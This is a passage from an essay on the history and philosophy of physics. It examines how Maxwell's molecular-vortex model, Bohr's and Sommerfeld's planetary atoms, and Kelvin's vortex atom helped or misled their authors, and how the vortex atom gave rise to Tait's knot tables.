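which describes a wave with speed v. Without the displacement current, the right-hand side of the lower equation would be zero and there would be no wave. The stiffness and density of cells do not appear anywhere.

Maxwell kept one machine as an illustration, in which two driving wheels share a heavy flywheel. Speeding up one wheel pushes the other backwards, just as a growing current drives an opposite current in a neighbouring wire. In his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) he went further and treated the connections between currents as a machine whose inner workings we need not know. He later compared this approach to bell-ringers working ropes that pass through the ceiling. If they know how the energy of the machinery above depends on the positions and speeds of the ropes, they can predict how the ropes will move without seeing the machinery. Chalmers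 objects that the displacement current fits this comparison badly, because the ringers can see and feel their ropes, but nobody could detect the displacement current directly until Heinrich Hertz's experiments with radio waves in the late 1880s.

### Did he need the model?

In *The elaboration of the molecular-vortex model*, Siegel (1992) holds that Maxwell seriously intended the model as a description of reality, and that it was particularly important background to the displacement current and the electromagnetic theory of light. The philosopher Nancy Nersessian also thinks the model contributed to the discovery, but as an aid to reasoning whose details Maxwell did not believe. Bokulich reports that, according to Nersessian, Maxwell had to construct his own source for the analogy because no existing system had the right features, and then abstracted general relations from it. Nersessian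 thinks he made the cells elastic because the mechanism would not have worked otherwise.

Chalmers argues that Maxwell succeeded in spite of his search for a mechanism, and that his reasons for introducing displacement were electrical, not mechanical. Maxwell's text partly supports this. Maxwell introduced displacement as "independent of any theory about the internal mechanism of dielectrics" (insulators), and credited the idea to Faraday and the Italian physicist Ottaviano Mossotti. But Faraday and Mossotti had in mind electricity shifting within the molecules of a material, and the new law also needs displacement in empty space, where there are no molecules. The model helped there because its elastic cells fill all space. Maxwell had other reasons for making the cells elastic too. They could turn against the wheels without wasting energy, and the wave theory of light already required an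 elastic ether.

Chalmers's objection to the wave speed is stronger. The speed depends on how the cells resist compression, which Maxwell could not know. If m is their stiffness against distortion and k their resistance to compression, his result is

v² = 3πm / (1 + 5m/3k)

If the cells are like a solid whose particles attract and repel each other in pairs, m/k is 6/5 and v² is πm. If they are like a jelly, which is easy to distort but very hard to compress, v² is close to 3πm. Maxwell said the truth must lie between these limits and judged the solid more probable. That choice made the wave speed exactly equal to v.

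He also made a mistake in his formula for the wave speed. In his equations for the elastic cells, the force that resists a sideways shear is m/2 times the amount of shear, but he used m in the formula. This made the speed too high by a factor of √2, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed in 1902. In the table below, the left-hand speeds follow Maxwell's formula and the right-hand ones correct the mistake.

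| Material of the cells | Maxwell's formula, km/s | Corrected, km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Solid with forces between pairs of particles | 310,740 | 219,700 |
| Jelly that hardly compresses | 179,400 | 126,900 |

Once the mistake is corrected, no material within Maxwell's limits gives the speed of light. The corrected formula gives that speed only if the cells, rather like cork, do not bulge sideways when squeezed. The close agreement with Fizeau's measurement was therefore not evidence for the cells.

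Duhem suspected that Maxwell already knew the answer he wanted and fitted the model to it. Maxwell told Faraday that he had worked out the formulas in the country, before he saw Weber's number. Siegel believes him, and thinks Maxwell made his error because he expected a simple relation between stiffness and density. Either way, the model did not have to be accurate for the number to come out roughly right. If a wave's speed depends only on electric and magnetic constants, it must be v multiplied by some numerical factor, because v is the only speed that can be formed from those constants. The model gave Maxwell the idea of such a wave and a factor that happened to be right.

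Chalmers, following historian Joan Bromberg, correctly adds that the model does not explain how electricity and magnetism produce light waves. Maxwell found the speed in 1862 by applying the standard formula for waves in an elastic solid to the cells, not, as Longair writes, by solving his corrected field equations. He used the displacement current only at an earlier step, to show that v was the ratio Weber and Kohlrausch had measured. He did not derive the waves from the field equations until 1865.

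Maxwell's mechanical model probably led him to the displacement current sooner than he would have found it otherwise. In the *Treatise* he defended the displacement current on the ground that the laws of electromagnetism are very hard to reconcile with currents that do not form closed loops. That argument does not depend on the model, and Maxwell already knew in 1856 that Ampère's law had been tested only on closed currents. But he did not add the missing term until he had the model, which is some evidence that it helped. The Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz did without a model. In 1867 he arrived at an electrical theory of light by a different route and saw no need for an ether. Within Maxwell's model, the idea of an elastic medium filling all space probably mattered more than the idle wheels.

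The ether also had drawbacks. In Maxwell's theory, charge was a by-product of the state of the medium, and he thought the idea of a "molecule of electricity" did not fit the theory. Chalmers notes that the electron theory of the 1890s grew mainly out of the rival continental tradition, which treated electricity as a fluid. Maxwell also wrote that a magnetic field pushes on the wire that carries a current and not on the current itself. This puzzled the American physicist Edwin Hall, whose experiments showed that the field does act on the current. Still, Chalmers does not condemn mechanical explanation in general, since Maxwell's other great success was explaining heat in gases by the motion of colliding molecules.

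### Illustration or argument?

Nappo (2021), in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*, thinks that both Siegel and Nersessian misread Maxwell's method. He thinks Maxwell used analogies from 1856 to 1865 for the same two purposes, to make equations easier to grasp and to give some reason for believing new claims about the phenomena being modelled. On this reading, an analogy could support a conclusion even if Maxwell did not believe the mechanism was real, as long as the mechanism obeyed the known laws and had not been adjusted merely to fit the data.

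The best evidence for this is Maxwell's 1861 letter to Faraday, in which he wrote that there was now strong reason to think light and electromagnetism had the same medium, "whether my theory is a fact or not". This is hard to reconcile with Nersessian's claim that he held back from that inference, and it also fits poorly with Siegel's claim that he was proposing a true description of the medium. Nappo's evidence about the earlier papers is weaker. In 1856 Maxwell said he was adding nothing to what experiment had proved, whereas in 1862 he added a new term to a law.

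Nappo may be right about what Maxwell thought his analogy could do and still give it too much weight as evidence. The strongest support for the analogy was that its predicted wave speed matched the measured speed of light, but that match depended on a convenient choice of material and a mistake in the formula. The model was more valuable as a heuristic. It led Maxwell to treat empty space as something that could store energy and carry waves, an idea he could then test without the model.

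### What Maxwell said about his model

Maxwell said which parts of the model he did not believe. He admitted that the rolling contact between wheels and cells was awkward, and wrote, "I do not bring it forward as a mode of connexion existing in nature". In the *Treatise* he said that the model showed only that a mechanism could produce the same connections as the real one. He was less cautious about the cells, and thought that magnetism probably involves some kind of rotation in the medium. According to Siegel, he later lost confidence in parts of the model but never gave up the vortices. In 1865 he insisted that the energy of the electromagnetic field was literally mechanical energy.

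By the definition of a false analogy, the idle wheels were not false, because Maxwell did not claim that space contained them. His ether was false, because he did claim that space contained a medium with mass and elasticity. After Einstein's special theory of relativity, physicists in the early twentieth century came to treat the electromagnetic field as needing no medium. In 1867 Maxwell told the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait that his mechanism was to the true one "what an orrery is to the Solar system". An orrery is a clockwork model whose gears carry the planets round in the right order, though gears do not move the real planets. Maxwell's wheels did resemble those gears, but he wrongly assumed that there was a true mechanism for them to imitate.

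## Why did the planetary atom predict spectral lines correctly?

In 1911 the physicist Ernest Rutherford concluded that nearly all the mass of an atom sits in a tiny, positively charged nucleus. His colleagues Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden had fired alpha particles, which are fast helium nuclei, at thin metal sheets. As Baily (2012) explains in *Early Atomic Models*, only a small, massive core could account for the large angles at which some particles bounced off. The electrons had to be around this core, held by an electric attraction that, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance, so the atom looked like a small solar system. Two years later the Danish physicist Niels Bohr used this picture to calculate the spectrum of hydrogen, the set of frequencies at which the glowing gas emits light. Physicists still use his formula, although they no longer believe that electrons follow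 orbits.

### An atom that should collapse

A planet can circle the sun for billions of years because it loses almost no energy. An electron is charged, and by Maxwell's theory a charge gives off electromagnetic waves whenever its speed or direction changes. An orbiting electron should therefore lose energy, move closer to the nucleus, circle faster and radiate still more. Bohr (1913) noted in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules* that this would go on until the orbit was about as small as the nucleus. The frequency of the electron's light would rise continuously as it moved inward, producing a continuous band, whereas hydrogen emits only sharp lines.

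The planetary model also did not explain why all hydrogen atoms are the same size. A planet can orbit at any distance, and no combination of the charges and masses of an electron and a nucleus gives a length. Bohr noticed that a length could be formed by including Planck's constant, h, which Max Planck had introduced in 1900 to describe the radiation of hot bodies. If m is the electron's mass and e its charge, h²/(4π²me²) is a length. With the figures Bohr had, it came to 0.55 × 10⁻⁸ cm, about the radius of an atom.

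### From orbits to the Rydberg constant

Spectroscopists had known since 1885 that the visible lines of hydrogen follow a simple formula, which the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer had found by trial. Its general form is

ν = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here ν is the frequency of the light, n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers with n₂ larger than n₁, and R is the Rydberg constant, 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. If n₁ is 2 and n₂ is 3, the frequency is 5R/36, which corresponds to red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres. Nobody knew why R had this value.

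Bohr derived R in several ways. His first derivation relied on the odd rule that an electron captured by a nucleus emits light at half the frequency of its final orbit. The philosopher Vickers (2012), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, follows a more convincing version from a lecture that Bohr gave at the end of 1913. Let Z be the number of positive charges on the nucleus (1 for hydrogen), and W the energy needed to pull the electron away from it. Bohr made five assumptions:

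1. The electron orbits the nucleus as a planet orbits the sun. In a circle of radius r, W is Ze²/2r, and the number of turns per second, f, is given by f² = 2W³/(π²mZ²e⁴). This is Kepler's law of planetary periods in another form.
2. The electron can have only certain orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and does not radiate while it is in one of them. Bohr called these stationary states.
3. The atom emits light when the electron jumps to a lower state, and hν equals the energy it loses.
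4. The frequencies obey Balmer's formula. Together with the third assumption, this makes the energy of each state W = hR/n².
5. When n is very large, the light has the same frequency as the orbit, as it would in classical physics.

By Balmer's formula, a jump from state n to the one below emits light of frequency R(1/(n − 1)² − 1/n²), which is very close to 2R/n³ when n is large. Setting the square of this equal to f², with W = hR/n², gives

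4R²/n⁶ = 2h³R³/(π²mZ²e⁴n⁶)

The n⁶ cancels, leaving

R = 2π²mZ²e⁴/h³

For hydrogen, Bohr calculated a Rydberg frequency of 3.1 × 10¹⁵ Hz, about 6 per cent below the measured value. He correctly attributed the difference to errors in the values of e, m and h. He calculated m from e and the ratio e/m, so his result depended on the fifth power of e, and an error of 2 per cent in e changed it by about 10 per cent. Modern values of the constants give 3.290 × 10¹⁵ Hz.

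Bohr also noticed that if the orbits are circles, the electron's angular momentum (its mass times its speed times the radius) is always a whole multiple of h/2π. Many textbooks start from this rule. The table shows what later happened to each of his assumptions.

| Assumption | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The attraction weakens with the square of the distance | Kept |
| The electron follows a definite orbit | Dropped, except as an approximation for large n |
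| The atom has stationary states with fixed energies | Kept |
| Light carries off the energy difference, hν | Kept |
| The lines obey Balmer's formula | Kept with small corrections, and now derived from theory |
| For large n, light and orbit have the same frequency | Kept as a limit |
| Angular momentum comes in whole multiples of h/2π | Altered, since the lowest state has no orbital angular momentum, where Bohr gave it one unit |
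| The nucleus stays still | Altered within months |

Bohr's calculation depends little on orbits. He needed Kepler's law only to find the orbital frequency, and he used that frequency only for states with a very large quantum number n. For small n the planetary picture fails badly, since an electron that jumps from the second state to the first emits light at three times the frequency of the orbit it leaves. The difference shrinks to 1.5 per cent for a jump from the hundredth state to the one below, and to 0.015 per cent from the ten-thousandth. According to Vickers, the philosopher John Norton showed in 2000 that the derivation still works if one assumes orbits only at large n and knows only the energies of the other states.

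Norton (2021), in *Mutually Supporting Evidence in Atomic Spectra*, adds that Bohr did not have to assume discrete energies, because he could infer them from the spectrum. In 1908 the Swiss physicist Walther Ritz had pointed out that the frequencies of certain lines add up to the frequency of another. For example, 5R/36 and 7R/144 add up to 3R/16, and hydrogen has lines at all three frequencies. Bohr could explain this because an electron that drops from the fourth state to the third and then to the second loses as much energy as one that drops from the fourth to the second directly. This explanation works whatever the electron does between jumps.

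The planetary atom predicted hydrogen's spectral lines correctly mainly because Bohr relied on the orbits only where an electron does behave much like a planet. He took the rest from Balmer's formula and from quantum rules that had no counterpart in the solar system.

### The helium test

Bohr knew the spectrum of hydrogen before he built his theory, so its agreement with that spectrum was not a severe test. Helium was a better one. In the 1890s astronomers at Harvard had found unfamiliar lines in the light of the star ζ Puppis, and in 1912 the British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced the same lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. Many people thought they came from an unusual form of hydrogen, because they fitted Balmer's formula if one of the whole numbers became a half-number:

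ν = R(1/2² − 1/(m + ½)²)

where m is now a whole number. Multiplying the top and bottom of each fraction by 4 turns this into

ν = 4R(1/4² − 1/(2m + 1)²)

which contains only whole numbers. Bohr's constant is proportional to Z², so the factor of 4 is what he expected for a nucleus with two charges. He concluded that the lines came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons.

Fowler objected that the numbers did not quite agree. According to AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*, the measured ratio of the helium constant to the hydrogen constant was 4.0016, not 4. The discrepancy is only 0.04 per cent, but it shifts helium's line at 468.6 nanometres by about 0.2 nanometres, which spectroscopists could easily measure.

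Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy. In fact the electron and the nucleus both move around their common centre of mass, as a planet and the sun do. To allow for this, one replaces the electron's mass m with the reduced mass, m/(1 + m/M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times, so the ratio becomes

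4 × (1 + 1/1,836) / (1 + 1/7,294) = 4 × 1.000545 / 1.000137 = 4.00163

Bohr could not have tuned the correction to save his theory, because it contained no adjustable quantity. When Albert Einstein heard of the result at a conference in 1913, he said, "The theory of Bohr must then be right." Fowler accepted in April 1914 that the lines came from helium. He also used Bohr's formula to calculate the mass of the hydrogen nucleus from the spectra, and got 1,836 ± 12 electron masses.

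The comparison with the solar system helped directly here, since astronomers make the same correction for planets. Vickers thinks the correction may be awkward for selective realists, who credit a theory's successes to the parts it got right, because the nucleus seems to wobble only if the electron really orbits it. But quantum mechanics uses the same reduced mass for any two bodies that attract each other, whether or not they have orbits, so the difficulty is not serious.

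The correction also implies that two forms of hydrogen with nuclei of different mass should have slightly different spectra. Kragh (2013) reports in *The many faces of the Bohr atom* that Bohr and a colleague looked for such a shift, hoping to find hydrogen of mass 3. In 1932 Harold Urey, George Murphy and Ferdinand Brickwedde used the effect to find hydrogen of mass 2, called deuterium. The wavelength of its red line is about 0.18 nanometres shorter than that of ordinary hydrogen.

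### The same picture without Bohr's rules

Before Bohr, in 1904, the Japanese physicist Hantaro Nagaoka proposed an atom with a heavy positive centre and a ring of electrons around it, like Saturn and its rings. He based it on Maxwell's calculations from the 1850s, which showed that Saturn's rings could last if they consisted of many separate particles with a total mass much smaller than the planet's. Small disturbances would then make the particles oscillate about their places instead of breaking up the ring. Nagaoka hoped that similar oscillations of the electrons would explain the spectral lines.

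The analogy fails because the particles in Saturn's rings attract each other, but electrons repel each other. Charge also takes the place of mass in the atom, and the centre of a neutral atom has only as much charge as its electrons combined, so it cannot dominate them as Saturn dominates its rings. Putting many electrons in a ring reduces the radiation because their waves largely cancel, but Physics Today (1977) notes that a ring with enough electrons to do this may have too many to be stable. Nagaoka gave up the model within a few years.

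Nagaoka had roughly the right layout for the atom seven years before Rutherford found evidence for it, but it did not help him predict any spectral lines. Even if his ring of electrons had been stable, it would not have given him the Rydberg constant. Without Planck's constant, nothing in the model fixed the size of the atom, so its frequencies could have had any value.

The British mathematician John Nicholson came closer. In 1911 and 1912 he published calculations on rings of electrons around a small nucleus, and did use Planck's constant. Bohr reported that Nicholson could account with great accuracy for the ratios between unexplained lines from nebulae and the sun's corona, provided that these contained elements unknown on earth. Those elements do not exist, and physicists later traced the lines to ordinary elements, such as oxygen and iron, that had lost several electrons. Nicholson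 had assumed that the light had the same frequency as the ring's vibration. Bohr objected that an electron's frequency changes as soon as it starts losing energy, so a vibrating ring could not emit a sharp line. His own theory avoided this problem by separating the frequency of the light from that of the electron, which meant giving up part of the mechanical picture that Nagaoka and Nicholson had kept.

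### Sommerfeld's ellipses

A good spectroscope shows that some hydrogen lines are several lines close together. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley noticed this fine structure in 1887, and Bohr's formula did not explain it. The German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld explained it in 1916 by taking the planetary picture more seriously than Bohr had.

Planets move in ellipses, and all ellipses of the same length have the same energy, however narrow they are. Eckert (2013), in *How Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model of the atom (1913-1916)*, traces Sommerfeld's extension of the model to experiments by Johannes Stark, who had found that an electric field splits hydrogen lines into many components. Sommerfeld supposed that each of Bohr's energies belonged to several orbits, and that the field separated their energies. He therefore allowed only certain shapes of ellipse, labelled by a second whole number,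 k, that runs from 1 to n. The orbit is a circle when k equals n and becomes narrower as k decreases.

He then added Einstein's special theory of relativity. An electron on a narrow ellipse moves very fast when it passes close to the nucleus. Relativity changes its motion there, so that the ellipse slowly turns and the energy shifts a little. The result is

E = mc² / √(1 + α²Z² / (n − k + √(k² − α²Z²))²)

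where c is the speed of light and α, the fine-structure constant, is about 1/137. E includes the electron's energy at rest, mc². Without that part, the formula is very nearly

E = −(hRZ²/n²) × [1 + (α²Z²/n²)(n/k − ¾)]

The factor in front is Bohr's energy, and the part that depends on k is the fine structure. When n is 2, hydrogen's circular and elliptical orbits differ in energy by about one part in 75,000, which splits the red line by 0.016 nanometres. The energy splitting is sixteen times as large in ionised helium, where the German spectroscopist Friedrich Paschen measured it. He wrote to Sommerfeld that his results "agree everywhere most beautifully with your fine structures". Sommerfeld had known that the lines were split, but had not adjusted his theory to fit the size of the splitting.

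### A theory without spin

In 1928 the British physicist Paul Dirac derived Sommerfeld's fine-structure formula from a quantum theory without orbits. Modern textbooks attribute the fine structure largely to the electron's spin, a fixed angular momentum of half of h/2π that every electron has even at rest. Sommerfeld's theory did not include spin, which nobody proposed until 1925.

Many physicists think that two mistakes cancelled. Vickers cites the calculations of the physicist Stefan Keppeler, who found that Sommerfeld's quantum rule left out a half. Where Sommerfeld used k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a relativistic wave theory without spin has ½, 1½, 2½ and so on. Spin then adds or subtracts another half, which makes the numbers whole again. The two levels with n = 2 in hydrogen show the effect:

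| Theory | Numbers in place of k | Gap between the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld, 1916 | 1 and 2 | 10.9 GHz |
| Relativistic wave theory without spin | ½ and 1½ | 29.2 GHz |
| Dirac, 1928 | 1 and 2 | 10.9 GHz |

In his 2012 paper, Vickers uses the case against selective realism. If Sommerfeld's formula followed only from things he got right, such as the attraction between the electron and the nucleus, the discrete energies and relativity, one could derive it today without spin, because modern quantum mechanics contains all of these too. But the modern derivation needs spin, so Sommerfeld must have relied on at least one false assumption, and the obvious candidate is the orbits.

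Vickers later defended the realist in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*. The paper starts with Bohr's energies, which by 1915 physicists could derive from orbits without assuming Balmer's formula. Adding the missing halves to the quantum rules raises the sum of the two quantum numbers by one, but n only counts the states, so the energies stay the same. So at this level there are no errors to cancel. Classical mechanics lacks some of the structure of quantum mechanics, but the missing part makes no difference to these energies.

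Vickers then extends the argument to relativity. Dirac found that spin followed from making quantum mechanics relativistic, just as the turning of the ellipse followed from making Sommerfeld's orbits relativistic. In Vickers's view, spin and the turning of the ellipse have the same effect on angular momentum, so the theories share enough structure to explain why they agree. He also points out that some interpretations of quantum mechanics do not treat spin as a basic property of the electron, so a cautious realist need not believe in it. Against Keppeler, he argues that one cannot remove spin from Dirac's theory to see what difference it makes.

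This reply works better for Bohr's energies than for the fine structure. Physicists cannot remove spin from Dirac's theory, but they can replace an electron in an atom with a pion, a heavier particle with no spin. The pion's energy levels follow the version of the formula with half-integers. Sommerfeld's theory contains no spin, yet it is right for the electron, which has spin, and wrong for the pion, which does not. If the turning ellipse really reproduced the effect of spin, the theory's accuracy should not depend on which particle is orbiting. Sommerfeld was right that relativity separates levels that Bohr had thought equal, which explains why he found a splitting of about the right size. The exactness of his formula seems to be mostly luck.

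### Where the orbits failed

Physicists had trouble as soon as they applied the planetary atom to more than one electron. Neutral helium has only two, but Bohr and his assistant Hendrik Kramers could not find orbits for them that gave satisfactory results. They tried placing both electrons in one plane, and then in two crossing circles. For heavier atoms Bohr designed elaborate systems of interlocking ellipses, which he used to explain the periodic table. Kragh reports that many physicists assumed Bohr had detailed calculations to support these systems, but he did not.

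The theory gave the frequencies of the lines but not their brightness. If every possible jump happened, hydrogen would show lines that nobody observed, so physicists added rules about which jumps occur. Vickers, citing Kragh's earlier work, reports six versions of Sommerfeld's theory between 1916 and 1926 that differed only in these rules. None of the six versions matched the measurements perfectly. Quantum mechanics later explained why some jumps are rare or absent.

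The old quantum theory also never satisfactorily explained the anomalous Zeeman effect, the complicated way in which a magnetic field splits many spectral lines. Sommerfeld had asked Bohr about magnetic splitting in 1913, in his first letter about the new theory. The theory failed here because it left out the electron's spin, and a magnetic field acts on spin as well as on the electron's motion around the nucleus. The same omission did not make Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen inaccurate.

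Physicists differed over how literally to take the orbits. Bohr wrote to a philosopher in 1922 that in describing atoms "one is operating with analogies", but Kragh finds no sign that he doubted the orbits at the time. In December 1924 the Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli told Bohr that the energies and angular momenta of the stationary states were "much more real than the 'orbits'". Werner Heisenberg's quantum mechanics of 1925 left out the orbits. A year later Erwin Schrödinger's wave equation gave the same energies for hydrogen as Bohr's model, but replaced each orbit with a wave spread around the nucleus.

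Orbits are still a good approximation for very large atoms. Bohr calculated that the diameter of a hydrogen atom grows as n², so atoms in high states need more room than a gas in a tube allows. He used this to explain why astronomers had seen 33 of Balmer's lines in starlight while laboratories had seen only 12. Radio astronomers detected hydrogen atoms in states near n = 100 in 1965, and have since found some with n as high as 350, about a hundredth of a millimetre across. The electron in such an atom can behave much like a planet, as Bohr had assumed when he calculated the Rydberg constant.

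## Why did the vortex atom fail in physics but help found knot theory?

Nearly fifty years before Bohr's model of the atom, British physicists thought an atom might be a ring of whirling fluid, like a smoke ring, in a frictionless medium that filled all space. More than a dozen physicists and mathematicians developed the idea over about thirty years. None of it survives in atomic physics, but mathematicians kept the tables of knots that the Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait drew up to classify such atoms.

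### Rings that last for ever

The idea came from theorems that Helmholtz published in 1858 about a perfect fluid, which has no friction and cannot be compressed. Where such a fluid spins, a vortex line follows the axis of the spin, and a thin bundle of these lines is a vortex filament. Helmholtz proved that a filament always consists of the same particles of fluid, and that no part of the fluid can start or stop spinning. A filament's strength, its cross-section multiplied by its speed of rotation, is the same all along its length and never changes. If the flow stretches a filament to twice its length, its cross-section halves and the fluid spins twice as fast.

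Helmholtz also concluded that a filament must either end at the boundary of the fluid or close into a ring. Falconer (2019), in *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era*, links this to Helmholtz's analogy between vortices and electric wires, which must form closed circuits, and notes that the conclusion has no sound basis in topology. A vortex line can wind forever without meeting itself, but closed rings are possible, and Helmholtz's successors needed only those.

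In January 1867 Tait showed some friends in Edinburgh, including William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), an apparatus that puffed out smoke rings. When two rings struck each other at an angle, they bounced apart and quivered like rubber. Kelvin already knew Helmholtz's theorems on vortex motion, and within weeks he proposed that atoms are vortex rings in a perfect fluid, which most physicists came to identify with the ether.

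Kelvin's *On Vortex Atoms* (1867) argues that vortex rings in a perfect fluid would be permanent and elastic by the laws of motion, whereas chemists who believed in perfectly hard atoms had to assume these properties. Kelvin also showed his audience wire models of knotted and linked rings. No vortex line can pass through another, so a knotted ring would keep the same knot forever, and each element could be a different knot or link.

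Vortex atoms could also vibrate, which might explain why each element emits light of its own particular frequencies. Kelvin could calculate the vibrations only for a long, straight vortex. If its cross-section has i bulges, they travel round at (i − 1)/i times the speed of the fluid's rotation, so the vortex vibrates i − 1 times per turn of the fluid. An oval cross-section has two bulges, so it vibrates once per turn. The wobbles Kelvin had seen in smoke rings were much slower. He supposed that similar wobbles produced sodium's yellow light, which vibrates about 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second, so the vortices in a sodium atom would have to spin many more times a second than that.

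Sodium's yellow light consists of two lines of nearly equal frequency and brightness. Kelvin thought a single ring could not vibrate in two such similar ways, and suggested that the sodium atom was a pair of linked rings. By April 1867 he had added a footnote saying that a single vortex line might be enough.

### Why Maxwell admired it

Maxwell, whose own whirling cells were part of the ether rather than matter, praised the vortex atom in an 1875 encyclopaedia article that Chalmers quotes at length. He argued that someone who believed in hard atoms could choose their shapes, and that a follower of Roger Boscovich, who in the eighteenth century had treated atoms as points surrounded by forces, could invent a new force for each new phenomenon. A follower of Kelvin, he wrote, "has no such resources". The fluid had inertia, constant density and perfect mobility, and everything else had to be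 calculated from these properties. Maxwell admitted that the difficulties of calculation would be enormous, but wrote that "the glory of surmounting them would be unique".

He was right that nobody could adjust the forces, but physicists could still choose the shape of each atom. The mathematician William Clifford objected that a creator would have had to set at least 63 forms of ring in motion, one for each known element. The sodium footnote shows the same weakness, because Kelvin could replace one shape with another before he had calculated the spectrum of either.

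### What the physicists could calculate

J. J. Thomson, who later discovered the electron, made the most serious attempt to get testable results. In a prize essay published in 1883 he asked how many equal vortices could circle round a common centre without a small disturbance breaking up the arrangement. In modern form, n vortices are stable if

k(n − k) < 2(n − 1)

for every whole number k from 1 to n − 1. For six vortices the largest value on the left is 9, against 10 on the right. For seven, both sides are 12, so the arrangement is on the borderline, and Thomson counted it as unstable. He concluded that an atom could contain at most six linked rings and therefore combine with at most six others. This fitted the chemistry of the time, in which tungsten chloride, WCl₆, was the only known gas with six partners. But the theory also gave nitrogen and phosphorus a combining power of one, which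 chemists knew to be wrong.

*The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) describes worse problems with Thomson's theory of gases. A vortex ring grows larger and slower when it gains energy, so the molecules of a gas would slow down as the gas got hotter. The engineer Osborne Reynolds pointed out in 1883 that sound could not travel faster than the molecules carrying it, yet sound travels faster in hotter gas.

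Maxwell had found another difficulty in 1877. Physicists can measure how much more heat a gas needs to warm by one degree at constant pressure than at constant volume. If the energy is shared equally among f independent kinds of motion in each molecule, the ratio of the two amounts is

1 + 2/f

Experiments on gases with two atoms per molecule gave a ratio of specific heats of about 1.41. The standard theory, which divided energy equally among six kinds of motion, predicted 1.33. A vortex ring can vibrate in infinitely many ways, so the vibrations that might have explained the spectra would have absorbed all the heat and lowered the predicted ratio to 1. J. J. Thomson replied that the energy need not be shared equally. Quantum theory later showed that he was right about this, but he had no rule to replace equal sharing.

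Mass was also a problem. The Irish physicist George FitzGerald calculated in 1896 that, for a mercury atom to be 200 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, its ring would need a radius 14 times as large and about 2,800 times the volume, which disagreed with experiment. Nobody could derive gravity from the theory either. The German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff, who admired the theory, sighed, "If only it could explain gravitation". William Hicks, a former student of Maxwell, tried to derive gravity from pulsating hollow vortices, but his formula also implied a kind of matter that would repel ordinary matter.

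### Why they gave it up

The most damaging failure concerned permanence, the property that had first attracted Kelvin. Helmholtz had proved that a vortex ring cannot vanish, but not that it keeps its shape. Kelvin tried for years to prove that it does. A fluid motion is stable if its energy is a maximum or a minimum, but a vortex ring's energy rises with some small changes to the motion and falls with others, so this test could not show whether the ring was stable. He could prove stability only for a single straight column. By the late 1880s he had decided that the ring was unstable.

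Others stopped because they could not do the mathematics. Tait thought that fully analyzing a collision between two rings might occupy the best mathematicians in Europe for two or three generations. This difficulty also protected the theory, because its supporters could always say that no one had yet done the right calculation. FitzGerald answered his own objection about mercury by suggesting thicker rings or round vortices. Kragh concludes that no experiment refuted the vortex atom and that physicists abandoned it "by exhaustion" after it had failed for decades to produce results.

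Ratti and Zuchowski cite the vortex atom as a rare documented case of a failed generative analogy, and suggest that it failed because methods taken from vortices could not reveal what is inside an atom. The history only partly supports this, because in 1904 J. J. Thomson did adapt his vortex calculations to work out how electrons might arrange themselves inside an atom. His 1904 atom was also wrong, since it had no nucleus, so the vortex atom still did not lead to a correct theory of the atom. It did contribute to fluid mechanics. In a long paper written to support the vortex atom, Kelvin proved that the circulation around any closed loop of particles in a perfect fluid, the sum of the fluid's speed along the loop, never changes. Physicists still use this theorem.

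### Counting knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots are the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting it. If elements were knotted vortices, a list of possible knots would be a list of possible elements. Tait started such a list in 1876. He worried that a simple ring would have too few low vibrations to produce a complicated spectrum. In that case the elements had to be complicated knots, and he asked what had "become of all the simpler vortex atoms".

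Tait drew each knot as a flat curve that crosses itself, and mostly considered alternating knots, in which the string goes over and under in turn. Following the curve from any point, he labelled the odd-numbered crossings A, B, C and so on. The curve passes every crossing twice, once at an odd place and once at an even place, so the order of the letters in the even places describes the drawing. A letter cannot come twice in a row, since that would mean a loose loop that could be untwisted. With three crossings the only possible sequence is ACBACB, which describes the trefoil, the simplest knot.

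Tait then had to discard the sequences that no drawing could produce and decide which drawings showed the same knot. The mathematician Thomas Muir calculated how many sequences there were to check. The right-hand column of the table leaves out knots made by tying two simpler knots in the same string.

| Crossings | Sequences to check | Different alternating knots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
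| 5 | 13 | 2 |
| 6 | 80 | 3 |
| 7 | 579 | 7 |
| 8 | 4,738 | 18 |

Tait stopped his knot tables at seven crossings in 1877. He thought the small number of simple knots favoured the vortex atom, because it left few simple forms without a counterpart in nature, but there were far too few knots with up to seven crossings to match the known elements. In 1884 he published an appeal for help. Thomas Kirkman, a Lancashire clergyman who had studied the edges of polyhedra, sent him drawings, and Tait used them to extend the tables to ten crossings by 1885. Charles Little, an American professor of civil engineering, listed the alternating knots with eleven crossings in 1890 and the non-alternating ones with ten in 1899.

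Tait and his helpers could show that two drawings were the same knot by deforming one into the other, but they could not prove that two knots were different. Epple (1998) reports in *Topology, Matter, and Space, I* that mathematicians first checked Tait's tables rigorously in the 1920s. Tait's lists of alternating knots were correct and complete, but Little's tables had mistakes. His 1890 table left out some knots, which the English mathematician John Conway found around 1970, and his 1899 table contained a duplicate, which the American lawyer Kenneth Perko found in 1974. Little had wrongly believed that the number of right-handed crossings minus the number of left-handed crossings was the same for any two drawings of a knot, provided the drawings had no loose loops.

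### The conjectures

In October 1876 Tait gave the Royal Society of Edinburgh a sealed envelope containing the claim that an alternating drawing without loose loops always has the smallest possible number of crossings for its knot. He argued that the only way to remove a crossing is to twist part of the knot over, which creates another crossing elsewhere. This does not rule out a series of moves in which the number of crossings first rises and then falls below where it started.

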